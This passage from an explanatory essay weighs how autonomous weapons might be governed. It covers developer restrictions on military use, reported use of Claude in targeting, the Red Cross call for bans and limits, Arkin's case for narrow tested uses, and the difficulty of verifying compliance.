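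A government can't plan a campaign around software that a supplier might restrict halfway through, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But a developer knows a good deal about how its models fail, and should be free to say that a product is unfit for a particular use. Agreeing on the permitted uses before signing a contract would address both concerns better than arguing about them after the military has come to rely on the product.

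Amodei's argument concerns large general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether a small, frozen image classifier could safely recognise tanks. Evaluators would have to test the classifier to find out. The refusal did not keep Claude out of targeting. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Evaluators would therefore have reason to test such a model as a decision aid, even if it never controls a weapon.

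### The Red Cross proposal and narrow permissions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants governments to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and allowing their use only where civilians are absent. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

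A ban on unpredictable weapons would most affect those that learn in service, because nobody can test a version of the model that doesn't exist yet. It is harder to apply to frozen models. Evaluators can't predict which bus the notional weapon will mistake for an armoured carrier, but they may be able to estimate how often it makes that kind of mistake. Whether that makes the weapon predictable depends on how low the estimated error rate must be and how certain the estimate must be. The Red Cross proposal's "sufficiently" and the American directive's "sufficient confidence" both leave those thresholds undefined.

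People who, like Ronald Arkin, would permit narrow uses after strict tests could accept many of the limits the Red Cross wants. Both sides could accept an anti-tank weapon that no longer learns and operates for half an hour over ground empty of civilians. They would disagree about some of Arkin's examples, such as robots that clear rooms or counter snipers, because those machines would target people, which the Red Cross wants to prohibit.

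The Red Cross has a strong reason for drawing a line there. A model can learn the shape of a tank, but whether a man is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender can depend on what he is doing and why. Arkin's supporters could reply that soldiers get this wrong too, but that would be a stronger reply if someone had measured how often people and machines make this mistake in the same situations.

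Narrow permissions alone may also fail in practice, because a government that approves its own weapons can widen those permissions during a war, when the pressure to do so is greatest and the evidence is hardest to collect. A treaty would discourage this, but other countries would struggle to check compliance because a software change can determine whether the same drone waits for an operator or attacks on its own.
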